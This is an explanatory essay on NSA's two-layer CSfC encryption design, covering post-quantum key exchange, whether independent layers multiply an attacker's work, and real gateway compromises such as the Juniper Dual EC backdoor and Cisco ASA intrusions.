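AES is in much less danger. The best known general quantum attack reduces a search for a 256-bit key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach. Certificates face a different risk from key exchange, because an attacker who wants to impersonate an encryptor must forge a signature while the devices are connecting. An attacker with a quantum computer in 2040 could not use a forged certificate to read traffic recorded in 2026. For secrets that must last for decades, replacing the key exchange is therefore more urgent than replacing the certificates.

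### Keys shared in advance

One remedy is a pre-shared key, a long random number that staff load into both encryptors before they connect. The key never crosses the network, so the eavesdropper has no key exchange to attack. MACsec devices can use a pre-shared key and AES, without any elliptic curves, to protect the keys that encrypt the traffic.

IPsec is more complicated. In the current version of its key negotiation, IKEv2, an ordinary pre-shared key only proves identity, and the data keys still come from the Diffie–Hellman exchange. An organization could load pre-shared keys into every encryptor and remain exposed to a future quantum computer. An extension published in 2020 fixes this by mixing the pre-shared key into the data keys. If D is the secret that the encryptors derive from the elliptic-curve exchange, K is the pre-shared key and F is a one-way mixing function, the encryptors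 replace D with

D′ = F(K, D).

A quantum computer can recover D but not K, and a thief who steals K still needs D. K has to be truly random and about 256 bits long, because if it were a memorable password, an adversary with a quantum computer could test guesses at it against recorded traffic.

If only one layer has this protection, it matters which one. If the outer layer has it, someone who recorded traffic on the internet cannot break that layer and never sees the inner negotiation. But someone who recorded traffic on the gray network, inside the building, needs to break only the inner layer and could do so. If the inner layer has it instead, the user's data is safe from both eavesdroppers, but the one on the internet could break the outer layer and read the gray addresses.

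Pre-shared keys are also laborious to manage. If every pair of n sites needs its own key, a layer needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 190 for 20 sites and 1,225 for 50. With certificates, each encryptor needs only one of its own per layer. Staff must generate the pre-shared keys, deliver them securely, load them and replace them. Replacement matters because anyone who steals an old key and later gains access to a quantum computer can decrypt all the recorded traffic that the key protected. Adopting pre-shared keys therefore brings back some of the custody work that CSfC was meant to reduce.

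### New public algorithms

CNSA 2.0, which NSA announced in 2022, offers a remedy that does not require delivering secret keys. It replaces the vulnerable key exchange with ML-KEM-1024 and the vulnerable signatures with ML-DSA-87, and keeps AES-256. Both new algorithms rely on the difficulty of solving large systems of equations that contain small random errors. Nobody has published a fast way to solve such systems on an ordinary or a quantum computer.

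In ML-KEM, the first encryptor creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the second. The second uses that key to produce a random 32-byte secret and an encrypted form of it, then sends back the encrypted form. The first recovers the secret with its private key, so both now hold the same 32 bytes.

The messages are much larger than before:

| Item | Elliptic curve P-384 | CNSA 2.0 |
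|---|---|---|
| Key-exchange data, each way | 96 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Signature | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Public key in a certificate | 97 bytes | 2,592 bytes |

An ML-KEM-1024 public key does not fit in a 1,500-byte packet, and IPsec's own method for splitting long negotiation messages does not work on the first one. A 2023 extension to IKEv2 gets around this by adding ML-KEM after the first exchange:

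1. The encryptors carry out a normal elliptic-curve exchange with small messages and set up temporary encryption.
2. Under that encryption they exchange the ML-KEM public key and the encrypted secret, splitting the messages where necessary. They mix the new secret with the first one and replace their temporary keys.
3. They prove their identities with certificates and create the keys for user data.

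If S₀ is the secret that the encryptors derive from the first step, z is the ML-KEM secret, and N₁ and N₂ are random numbers that the two encryptors have sent each other, the second step produces a new starting secret, from which they derive all later keys:

S₁ = F(S₀, z, N₁, N₂).

An attacker with a quantum computer could recover S₀ and read the messages in the second step, but those messages contain only a public key and an encrypted secret. An attacker who found an ordinary mathematical flaw in ML-KEM would still have to break the elliptic-curve exchange. This combination does not protect the identity check against quantum attacks. That requires both CAs to issue ML-DSA certificates and every encryptor to be able to verify them.

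An organization can upgrade one layer before the other, as long as both ends of each layer support the same key exchange. Once both layers use CNSA 2.0, they will again share a mathematical foundation, one that cryptographers have studied for less time than the current one. An organization could avoid relying on one kind of key exchange by using ML-KEM in one layer and mixing a pre-shared key into the other, though both layers would still use AES.

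### The timetable

The new algorithms are an objective in the March 2026 packages, not a threshold (minimum) requirement, so a solution can still qualify with CNSA 1.0 in both layers. NSA dates the current Multi-Site Connectivity package March 27, 2026.

The purchasing rules are changing faster. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) describes a 2025 update to CNSSP-15, the CNSS policy on approved cryptography. The update deprecates CNSA 1.0 and sets dates for its successor. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives several of the deadlines for National Security Systems (NSS) and for the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War).

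| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | CNSA 2.0 is an objective in the CSfC packages |
| From January 1, 2027 | New commercial equipment that agencies acquire for NSS must support CNSA 2.0 |
| By December 31, 2030 | Agencies phase out NSS equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 |
| By December 31, 2030 | The Defense Department phases out symmetric-key methods |
| By December 31, 2031 | NSS must use CNSA 2.0, unless NSA has made an exception |
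| By 2035 | All NSS are quantum-resistant |

Equipment supports an algorithm if it can run it. An encryptor bought in 2027 may support ML-KEM while the encryptor at the other end still needs the older key exchange. An agency that buys two CNSA 1.0 encryptors just before the deadline must upgrade or replace them within about four years.

Mondaq also lists an earlier deadline, December 31, 2025, for certain NSS already validated against a NIAP or CSfC profile. That deadline cannot have required every CSfC solution to use CNSA 2.0, because NSA still treated the new algorithms as optional three months later.

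The Defense Department set its 2030 deadline in a memorandum of November 20, 2025, and the deadline directly affects the first remedy, pre-shared keys. Mondaq's summary lists a 2030 phase-out of "symmetric keys" and, separately, one of pre-shared keys. "Symmetric keys" presumably refers to ways of distributing keys, since AES is a symmetric algorithm and CNSA 2.0 retains it. A military office that adopts pre-shared keys now should therefore plan to replace them with the new public algorithms within a few years.

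The Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) sets federal deadlines under an executive order of June 22, 2026 that speeds up the change across the government, but it excludes NSS. NSA and CNSS set the dates for those systems, and NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) lists a further announcement of post-quantum measures on October 1, 2026, six months after the current packages.

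## Whether two layers multiply an attacker's work

NSA's case for layering in the March 2012 draft comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The approved algorithms are strong enough that one layer of them would do.
2. A single product may still fail, through a programming error, an operator's mistake or deliberate sabotage.
3. Two suitably independent products seldom fail because of the same flaw.
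4. An adversary is therefore much less likely to get through two layers than through one.

Without giving a figure, NSA wrote that a second layer makes a successful attack on the whole solution less likely, "particularly if the layers exhibit suitable independence." It also wrote that its product rules raise the effort an attack requires.

A second layer adds to an attacker's work. If a team needs a year to find a way through one gateway, it needs about two years for two different gateways. The defender can gain much more from the attacker's lower chance of success, but only if the layers fail independently. The chance of breaking both is then the chance of breaking one multiplied by the chance of breaking the other.

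### Two ciphers in a row

Encrypting twice with the same kind of cipher adds far less strength than the key lengths suggest. The standard example is DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, which has a 56-bit key. Two DES keys make 112 bits, so one might expect an attacker to need about 2¹¹² trials. The meet-in-the-middle attack needs about 2⁵⁷. The attacker must know one block of the original text, M, and its double encryption, C:

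1. Encrypt M under every possible inner key and store the 2⁵⁶ results in a table.
2. Decrypt C under every possible outer key and look up each result in the table.
3. Treat each match as a candidate pair of keys, and test it on a second known block.

The third step is necessary because about 2⁴⁸ wrong pairs will match the first block by accident, and almost none of them will also match the second. The table would take up roughly a million terabytes, but the attack needs only twice as many cipher operations as breaking single DES. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Multiple encryption* (2012), credits the attack to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. In a 1981 analysis of multiple encryption, Ralph Merkle and Hellman extended the idea to a form of triple encryption.

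An attacker does not need the table against nested tunnels. Every gray packet starts with an address header in a predictable format, so someone guessing the outer key can tell when a guess is right. The attacker can therefore search for the outer key first and then the inner one. With AES-256, this takes 2²⁵⁶ + 2²⁵⁶ = 2²⁵⁷ trials, the same as for a single layer with a key one bit longer.

Two layers require only two searches of 2²⁵⁶ keys, not 2⁵¹² trials, but this matters little in practice because an attacker cannot finish even one such search. A machine that had tested a billion billion keys every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 2¹¹⁸ of them by now.

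A second cipher might also weaken the first. Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich proved in 1985 that a chain of ciphers with independent keys is at least as hard to break as its strongest member. In 1993 Ueli Maurer and James Massey showed that this holds only if the attacker cannot exploit patterns in the original text. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only the cipher that encrypts first, which in CSfC is the inner layer. The first cipher's output could contain patterns that help someone attack the second, though Green calls Maurer and Massey's example of this very contrived. They also proved that the guarantee covers every cipher in the chain if the order of encryption doesn't matter. AES-GCM encrypts by combining the data with a stream of key-dependent bits, and applying two such streams gives the same result in either order, so the user's data should get the full guarantee.

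Amir Herzberg's 2002 proof uses a more modern definition of security, under which an attacker who picks two messages cannot tell which of them a ciphertext contains. If either layer meets that standard, so does the combination. Someone with a method for breaking the pair could take a message encrypted only under layer A, encrypt it again under layer B with a key of their own, and run the method on the result, which would break A. The same approach would break B.

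The proof holds only if the two layers use independent keys. If a designer used the same key and starting value for both layers in this kind of encryption, the second pass would cancel the first and the original text would be sent unencrypted. CSfC avoids this because each tunnel negotiates its own keys. Herzberg also found that the result fails under stricter definitions of security, in which the attacker may alter ciphertexts. Green gives the example of an outer layer that does not detect tampering, so an attacker could change its padding without the receiver noticing. This gap has little practical effect in CSfC's network tunnels because both layers check for changes.

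The theorems therefore support NSA's first premise only indirectly. They show that the second layer does no harm, but they guarantee little extra strength if AES is sound, and a failure of AES would defeat both layers.

### Faulty products and Green's objection

In a post published six weeks before NSA's draft, Green argued that multiple encryption "addresses a problem that mostly doesn't exist." Modern ciphers rarely break, while malware and programming errors are common. Encrypting a file with AES and then with another cipher in the same program protects against a break in AES, but not against bugs in the program.

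This is a good objection to a chain of ciphers, but NSA shared Green's view of ciphers and, like him, worried about bugs. Green's post accepted programming errors as a reason to encrypt twice on separate devices of different kinds. He mentioned the government's hope that combinations of consumer products could match certified hardware, but he doubted it would work because he suspected that Foxconn, the contract manufacturer, would soon make all consumer products. Green and NSA therefore differed mainly about the third premise, that the two products can be independent.

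Adding layers of encryption does not protect against malware on a user's computer, because the malware reads the data before any layer encrypts it.

### What happened when 27 people wrote the same program

The best-known experiment on independent failure, reported in John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), studied N-version programming rather than encryption. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the finished versions vote on each answer. Airbus had already used two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption, which nobody had properly tested, that programs written independently also fail independently.

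Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The system reads radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes in every program.

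Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

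About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. Using two universities did not prevent shared faults, since those found in the preliminary analysis all occurred at both. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these points and that some parts of the problem were simply harder than others.

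A double-encrypted link exposes its contents only if both layers fail, so the figures for pairs of programs are more relevant here than the vote. They can be calculated from the published counts:

| Average over all programs or pairs | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Two programs, both failing on the same input | 13 |
| Two programs, if failures had been independent | 0.4 |

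A pair of programs failed about 36 times as often as it would have if their failures were independent, but only about 1/54 as often as a single program. According to the University of Washington lecture slide *Probably not*, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. The pair's improvement over a single program was considerably larger than an additive benefit.

These results may overstate the protection, though, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs that cause failures rather than sending random ones, and can use a different input against each layer. Of the 27 programs, 21 (78 percent) failed at least once. In 90 of the 162 possible pairs with one program from each university (56 percent), both programs failed at least once. The second program would therefore have been only a modest obstacle to someone with time to search all million inputs.

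Knight and Leveson were careful not to overstate their result. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of outside experience. They concluded only that calculations based on independence exaggerate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method fails. Some of its supporters objected strongly, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

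### Later evidence on diversity

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

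Many of the failures came from the same geometric mistake. The programs drew the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both sometimes failed, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Even so, when Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

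Two IPsec gateways resemble these programs in that both manufacturers work from the same public specifications. If one passage is hard to implement correctly, both may get it wrong. Combining IPsec with TLS or MACsec should avoid some of these shared mistakes, since the two layers then follow different specifications.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, gave the mathematics for a security setting. They applied it to pairs of intrusion detectors, but it also suits two layers of encryption. For any attack x, let a(x) be the chance that x defeats layer A, and b(x) the chance that it defeats layer B. Let Q_A and Q_B be the averages of these chances over all the attacks the system may face. If the two outcomes are independent for each particular attack, then

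P(both layers fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(a, b).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the attacks that tend to defeat one layer also tend to defeat the other, and zero if there is no such tendency. Even devices that never influence each other can therefore have correlated failures, because some attacks are hard for any gateway to resist. The covariance can also be negative, if each layer is strongest where the other is weak, and two layers then protect better than they would if their failures were independent.

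Littlewood and Strigini wrote that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct," but that diverse systems have been much more reliable on average than single programs. They wrote that a designer can reduce the covariance by separating the teams and equipment, forcing the teams to use different methods, or choosing each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get through the other. NSA's rules require the products to be separate and to use different operating systems. The rules do less to match one product's strengths to the other's weaknesses, and when both layers use IPsec, those strengths and weaknesses may be largely the same.

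The size of the covariance for a real pair of gateways is hard to estimate. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diversity brings some gain but no agreement on how much. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. However, Lyu and colleagues defended the assumption in 2003 after a study of many independently developed versions, according to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016). NSA assessed the design for its 2012 draft without assuming any specific products, so it could not have measured how a particular pair fails.

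Shared code is a more direct problem than shared misunderstanding, because products from competing vendors can contain the same flaw. In March 2012, the OpenSSL project released version 1.0.1 of its cryptographic library with the flaw later called Heartbleed, which let anyone who could connect to an affected server read pieces of its memory, sometimes including private keys. When researchers disclosed the flaw two years later, both Cisco and Juniper had products to fix. It was in OpenSSL's TLS code, so it did not expose IPsec tunnels directly, but it could affect a TLS layer or a device's management page.

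Two programmers are less likely to happen to write the same back door than to make the same honest mistake, such as misreading the same sentence. David Wheeler made this point about compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). He argued that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine a defense that compares two compilers to expose a sabotaged one, because a working back door in a compiler takes skill to write and changes the program considerably.

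A saboteur may still reach both products through something they share. Littlewood and Strigini used the internet's 13 root name servers as an example. Guessing a separate password for each server takes about 13 times the work of guessing one, but an attacker who finds a back door in software that all the servers run has hardly any extra work. The same applies to Green's worry about Foxconn.

### A worked example

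The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that in any given year each layer has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that a capable attacker can find and use. If the layers are fully independent, the chance that both have one is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent.

If each layer has a 5 percent chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 0.25 percent, which makes two layers 20 times safer than one. Now suppose that a tenth of the flaws are shared, so that the same flaw opens both layers. The chance of a shared flaw is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. Each layer also has a 4.5 percent chance of a flaw of its own, and the chance that both do is 0.045 × 0.045, or about 0.20 percent. The total is about 0.70 percent, nearly three times the figure for independent flaws, and shared flaws account for about 70 percent of it. In Littlewood and Strigini's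 equation, the product is still 0.25 percent and the covariance is about 0.45 percent.

Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model. If p is the chance that one layer has a usable flaw and β is the shared fraction, then

P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 5 percent, the result depends heavily on β:

| Share of flaws that open both layers | Chance that both layers are open in a year | Improvement over one layer |
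|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 20 times |
| 1% | 0.30% | 17 times |
| 5% | 0.48% | 11 times |
| 10% | 0.70% | 7 times |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2 times |
| 100% | 5% | none |

P(both) cannot fall below the first term, βp, so two layers can be at most 1/β times safer than one. If a tenth of flaws are shared, the limit is ten times, however good the products are. If better engineering cut p from 5 percent to 1 percent, P(both) would fall from 0.70 percent to about 0.11 percent, and over 90 percent of the remaining risk would come from shared flaws. With p still at 5 percent, adding a third layer exposed to the same shared flaws would only reduce the risk from 0.70 percent to about 0.51 percent. An agency that already has two good products therefore gains more from checking what they share than from adding another.

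How much a second layer helps depends as much on the attacker's strength as on the quality of the products. It helps most when the attacker would already struggle to break each layer alone. An attacker who can find a usable flaw in almost any product, say with a 90 percent chance for each layer, still has an 81 percent chance of breaking both, even if the layers are completely independent. The pairs of student programs showed the same effect.

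### Intruders and recordings

The example counts two flaws in the same year as a success for the attacker, but breaking into a running network usually requires both flaws to be open at the same time. If each flaw stays open for 30 days before an administrator installs a patch, and the two flaws appear at random times in the year, their open periods overlap in only about 16 percent of cases. That would reduce the 0.25 percent for independent layers to about 0.04 percent. The reduction does not apply to shared flaws, because they open both layers at the same time unless one manufacturer issues its patch sooner.

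Fast patching makes two layers much stronger against live attacks. The advantage shrinks if an attacker uses a flaw to plant software on the outer encryptor, because the attacker may keep control after the patch and wait for a flaw in the inner one. The inner encryptor's logs may reveal such an attacker, but only if an auditor reads them in time.

An eavesdropper who has recorded the encrypted traffic can wait much longer, so the two layers need not be weak at the same time. If someone finds a way to decrypt the inner layer first, the eavesdropper can keep the recording until someone finds a way to decrypt the outer one. A later patch protects new traffic but not traffic already recorded.

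Suppose, again with invented figures, that each layer of a 2026 recording has a 5 percent chance each year that someone will find a way to open it. Over ten years the chance for one layer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. For two independent layers it is 0.40 × 0.40, or about 16 percent. The table compares this with an attacker who needs both flaws in the same year:

| Chance of success within ten years | Independent layers | A tenth of flaws shared |
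|---|---|---|
| Live attack, both flaws in one year | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Recorded traffic, flaws in any years | 16% | 18% |

Sharing nearly triples the risk in the live attack but makes little difference for the recording, where separate flaws have so long to accumulate. If the secret has to last 25 years, the risk with independent layers rises to 52 percent.

A constant 5 percent is probably too pessimistic for recordings, since many flaws that let an intruder into a gateway do not let them decrypt its old traffic. If the gateway has already deleted a session's keys, an intruder who takes control of it later cannot recover that session. The dangerous flaws are those that let someone reconstruct the keys, such as a weakness in the key exchange or in the random numbers it uses.

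Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had a flaw of this kind from September 2006 to May 2008. A faulty change to its copy of OpenSSL left the random number generator with at most 32,768 possible starting points for a given type of computer. An eavesdropper could try them all, reproduce the secret numbers in a recorded key exchange and decrypt the session. Installing the corrected version protected later sessions, but the recordings remained readable. For information that must stay secret for a long time, the quality of each layer's random numbers and the prompt deletion of old keys therefore matter more than fast patches from the manufacturer.

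## What happens when one layer is broken

If one layer of a CSfC solution fails, the other still encrypts the user's data. But only one commercial product then protects that data, which NSA considered insufficient in the 2012 draft. The owner therefore needs to learn of the failure quickly. How likely that is depends on which encryptor failed and how.

### An attacker takes over the outer encryptor

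An attacker on the internet reaches the outer encryptor first. The outer firewall accepts packets only from known addresses, but an attacker who controls part of the route can send packets with those addresses, so the encryptor must withstand hostile negotiation messages.

An attacker who takes over the outer device can strip off the outer encryption and see the inner encryptors' addresses and the size and timing of their traffic, just as an observer on the gray network can. At a site with several classification levels, this shows how busy each level is. The attacker can also cut the connection, store the inner layer's encrypted packets for later, and send their own packets toward the inner encryptor. They cannot read the red data, because the inner keys never pass through the outer device. They also cannot pose as an inner encryptor, because they have no certificate from the inner CA.

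The gray firewall and the inner encryptor can both log the packets they refuse, and these logs can show that something is wrong. A refused packet is stronger evidence of trouble on a gray network than on an office network, where an intruder's probing can get lost among thousands of kinds of connection. The gray data network between two sites may carry only key negotiation and encrypted packets between two addresses. Any other packet means that the outer encryptor passed on something it should have blocked, or that someone sent the packet from inside the gray network. If such a packet also reaches the inner encryptor, the gray firewall has probably failed too.

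These filters detect an intruder who tries to go further, but not one who only listens. An attacker could hide the outer keys in ordinary-looking traffic, and an accomplice on the internet could use them to decrypt the outer layer from recordings. Nothing unusual would reach the gray firewall. Comparing traffic on the two sides of the outer encryptor might reveal unexplained extra traffic, since each gray packet should produce one black packet of a predictable length, but a well-hidden signal would not add any traffic.

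The 2012 draft made intrusion detection on the gray network optional. NSA's Continuous Monitoring Annex now sets requirements for monitoring mobile, Wi-Fi and multi-site solutions. Version 2.0.0 of the annex clarifies how often the collected data must be reviewed and adds requirements for monitoring dedicated outer VPNs. It also covers virtual user devices and lets an organization use mobile device management instead of monitoring on the device.

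A site that uses the same product as its outer encryptor and as the intrusion prevention system monitoring it could lose both to a single flaw. Every manufacturer with an intrusion prevention system in NSA's *CSfC Components List* also has an IPsec gateway there, and often the two entries are the same product running the same software.

### An attacker takes over the inner encryptor

NSA described the inner encryptor as less exposed to outside attack than the outer one, but more exposed to attack from within. An attacker on the red side is already inside the classified network, perhaps as an employee or through malware. If they take over the inner encryptor, they can read everything that passes between the sites, including data from computers they could not reach before. They may also be able to use it to get stolen data out of the building.

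An attacker who compromises the inner encryptor still has difficulty getting secrets out. If the inner encryptor sends red packets unencrypted, the gray firewall drops them because they are not IPsec traffic. The firewall also drops encrypted packets addressed to unapproved destinations. If the packets are correctly addressed but encrypted with a key the attacker knows, the firewall cannot distinguish them from legitimate traffic. However, the outer encryptor encrypts them again, so an attacker intercepting them on the internet still has to break the outer layer.

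A compromised inner encryptor could still leak data slowly by varying the timing of packets, which neither layer hides. At 100 packets a second and one bit per packet, a 5,000-character memo would take about seven minutes to leak, and a gigabyte would take about two and a half years. The outer layer would therefore do little to protect a password or a short message, but would prevent the theft of a large archive.

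Most of the evidence of this kind of insider attack would be on the red network, in administrators' login records and changes to the encryptor's settings. NSA's draft requires separate staff roles and strong authentication of administrators and auditors, but it describes insider attacks as the hardest to monitor and potentially the most harmful.

### Someone sabotages a product before delivery

A sabotaged encryptor can pass its tests and work normally for years. In the draft, NSA warned that a saboteur could tamper with one during development, production, updates, distribution, shipping or storage. The encryptors verify a signature or hash on each update, which stops an outsider from installing a false one. The check does not help if the saboteur changed the program inside the manufacturer's systems before it was signed.

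On December 17, 2015, Juniper, a maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change, present in versions released since 2012, replaced a constant in Dual EC, a random number generator that NSA had helped to design and standardize. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new constant could observe a VPN's opening messages, predict the device's next "random" numbers and decrypt the traffic. Another change gave administrator access to anyone who knew a certain password. Juniper released corrected software with the announcement, but traffic recorded during the previous three years could still be decrypted. The Juniper gateways that NSA currently lists run a different operating system, Junos.

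In a layered solution, a NetScreen device used as the outer encryptor would have exposed the gray traffic. Used as the inner encryptor, it would have exposed nothing to an internet eavesdropper until the outer layer also failed. In either position, the gray firewall and the inner encryptor's filters would have raised no alarm, because every packet was correctly formed. The encryptors' startup self-tests would not have helped much either, because they check that the cryptographic algorithms work, and the saboteur had altered the source of the random numbers. The best chance of finding such changes is to have an expert examine the software, which is how Juniper found them.

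Counterfeit devices can easily reach government buyers. In May 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment, some of which had reached the US military. Aksoy did it for profit, but a spy could supply tampered devices the same way.

### An administrator misconfigures a layer

Many mistakes are easy to notice. If the two ends of a tunnel have different settings or the wrong addresses, the tunnel does not open and users complain. The dangerous mistakes are harder to notice because the link still works.

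An administrator might leave an outdated algorithm on the list that an encryptor offers, and the device at the other end might choose it. The draft therefore requires administrators to remove every unapproved algorithm from the list. IPsec also has a "null" encryption option, which adds the usual headers but leaves the contents readable. A firewall that checks only a packet's type and addresses would let these unencrypted packets through. If the inner layer used null encryption, anyone on the gray network could read the classified data, and only the outer layer would protect it on the internet.

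NSA's main safeguard is a baseline, a record of how each encryptor should be set up. The system administrator and the auditor maintain it, and an automated process logs each change in detail. The log does not help if the baseline is wrong, so before approving a solution, testers must also check which packets cross it, how long its keys last and whether its encryptors reject certificates from untrusted authorities.

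### How often commercial gateways fail

The best-documented recent break-ins involved Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA), a line of firewalls that also serve as VPN gateways. In May 2025, several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on government organizations that used the older ASA 5500-X series. The attackers had combined two flaws in the devices' web service for remote users.

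Cisco published fixes on September 25, more than four months after it joined the investigation. On the same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued *Emergency Directive 25-03*. It gave agencies until the end of the next day to check their devices for intruders and install the fixes, and until September 30 to disconnect models that Cisco no longer supported. A few days after the disclosure, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, still counted more than 48,000 unpatched devices. In November, CISA reported that some agencies had marked devices as patched when they were still running vulnerable software.

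On some models, the attackers changed the startup code so that their malware survived restarts and updates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that the malware could capture packets, let the attackers past the VPN's login checks and suppress selected log messages. The owner therefore cannot rely on a compromised gateway's own logs to reveal the attack. In a CSfC solution, the gray firewall and the inner encryptor keep separate records, an advantage over a single commercial gateway. After such an attack, the owner should replace the outer encryptor and revoke its certificate, since a software update may not remove the intruder.

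NSA had once approved some of the affected models. Its *Archived Components List* shows that it removed the ASA 5525-X, 5545-X and 5555-X, listed as intrusion prevention systems, on October 20, 2021. Customers have two years to replace a removed product, so nobody should still have been relying on that approval when the attacks became public. NSA removed a later entry, for the 5508 and 5516 models with different software, only in March 2025, so existing customers may keep those until March 2027. Cisco said it had seen no successful attacks on these two models, which verify their startup code.

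The current list includes newer Cisco hardware running ASA 9.20 or a related system, FTD 7.4. The two flaws also affected both systems until Cisco released fixes in September, so listed products had the flaws despite NSA's approval.

Other manufacturers have had similar trouble. The table draws on findings by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (Fortinet), the security company Volexity (Ivanti and the first Palo Alto case), Shadowserver (the second Palo Alto case), and CISA (the Cisco controllers).

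| Product | First known attacks | Fix or disclosure | Reported scale | Status on NSA's lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortinet FortiGate | At least two months before disclosure | December 12, 2022 | About 14,000 devices before disclosure, 20,000 in all | Removed as an intrusion prevention system in March 2020 |
| Ivanti Connect Secure | December 3, 2023 | First fixes January 31, 2024 | More than 1,700 devices by mid-January | Not among the current IPsec gateways |
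| Palo Alto PAN-OS, remote access service | March 26, 2024 | First fixes April 14, 2024 | No firm count | Version 11.1, one of those affected, completed evaluation in September 2024 |
| Palo Alto PAN-OS, management page | November 2024 | November 18, 2024 | About 2,000 devices | Version 11.1, evaluated two months earlier, was affected |
| Cisco SD-WAN controllers | 2023 | February 25, 2026 | No public count | Cisco's routers are listed as gateways, but the controllers are not |

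In four of these five cases, attackers had weeks, months or years to use the flaw before a fix was available, so prompt patching would not have kept them out. NSA requires manufacturers to promise to fix vulnerabilities "in a timely fashion," but the public description of the agreement does not give a number of days.

NSA's configuration rules would have blocked many of these attacks anyway. The 2012 draft allows an encryptor's ports on the gray and black networks to accept only key negotiation, encrypted packets and a few approved control messages. The attacks on the Cisco firewalls, Fortinet, Ivanti and Palo Alto's remote access service all used web services, whose traffic these ports should block. The other Palo Alto attack needed access to the management page, which should be on a separate network in a CSfC solution.

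To guard against problems at the manufacturer, the draft also requires customers to disable any feature that lets an encryptor contact its manufacturer. In 2025 SonicWall, which has gateways on the current list, disclosed that intruders had taken customers' firewall settings from its cloud backup service. In January 2026, attackers used Fortinet's cloud login service to get into customers' firewalls, including some that were fully updated, and Fortinet temporarily shut the service down.

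Flaws in key negotiation are more serious for CSfC, because encryptors must accept negotiation messages. In February 2016, Cisco fixed such a flaw in its ASA software that could let a remote attacker take control without logging in. WatchGuard, whose products are not on the current list of gateways, disclosed a similar flaw in September 2025. By November, CISA had confirmed that attackers were using it.

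The Cisco case involved a different weakness, in the controllers that manage connections among an organization's sites. Attackers got past the controllers' login checks for more than two years before CISA issued *Emergency Directive 26-03*. One controller can change the settings of many gateways, so if the same controller managed both layers of encryption, an attacker who took it over would not need to find a flaw in either encryptor. CSfC's separate management networks address this danger.

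### No public breach of both layers

There is no public evidence that an attacker has ever broken through both layers of a CSfC solution, but this is only weak evidence that the design works. Operators of National Security Systems do not normally publish their incidents, and CISA's emergency directives do not apply to those systems. NSA classifies the risk assessment for each capability package and distributes it through classified networks. Without a public count of solutions or attempted attacks, nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate. An eavesdropper who decrypted recorded traffic might also leave no trace for the owner to report.

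Capable attackers have repeatedly broken commercial gateways, including products from manufacturers on NSA's list, so it is realistic to plan for losing the outer layer. Little is publicly known about how often the same attackers could also defeat an inner encryptor that they can reach only through a monitored gray network.

### When AI systems look for the flaws

AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system that some firewalls use. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which both make gateways on NSA's list, were among several companies that got early access to the model so that they could fix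 their products.

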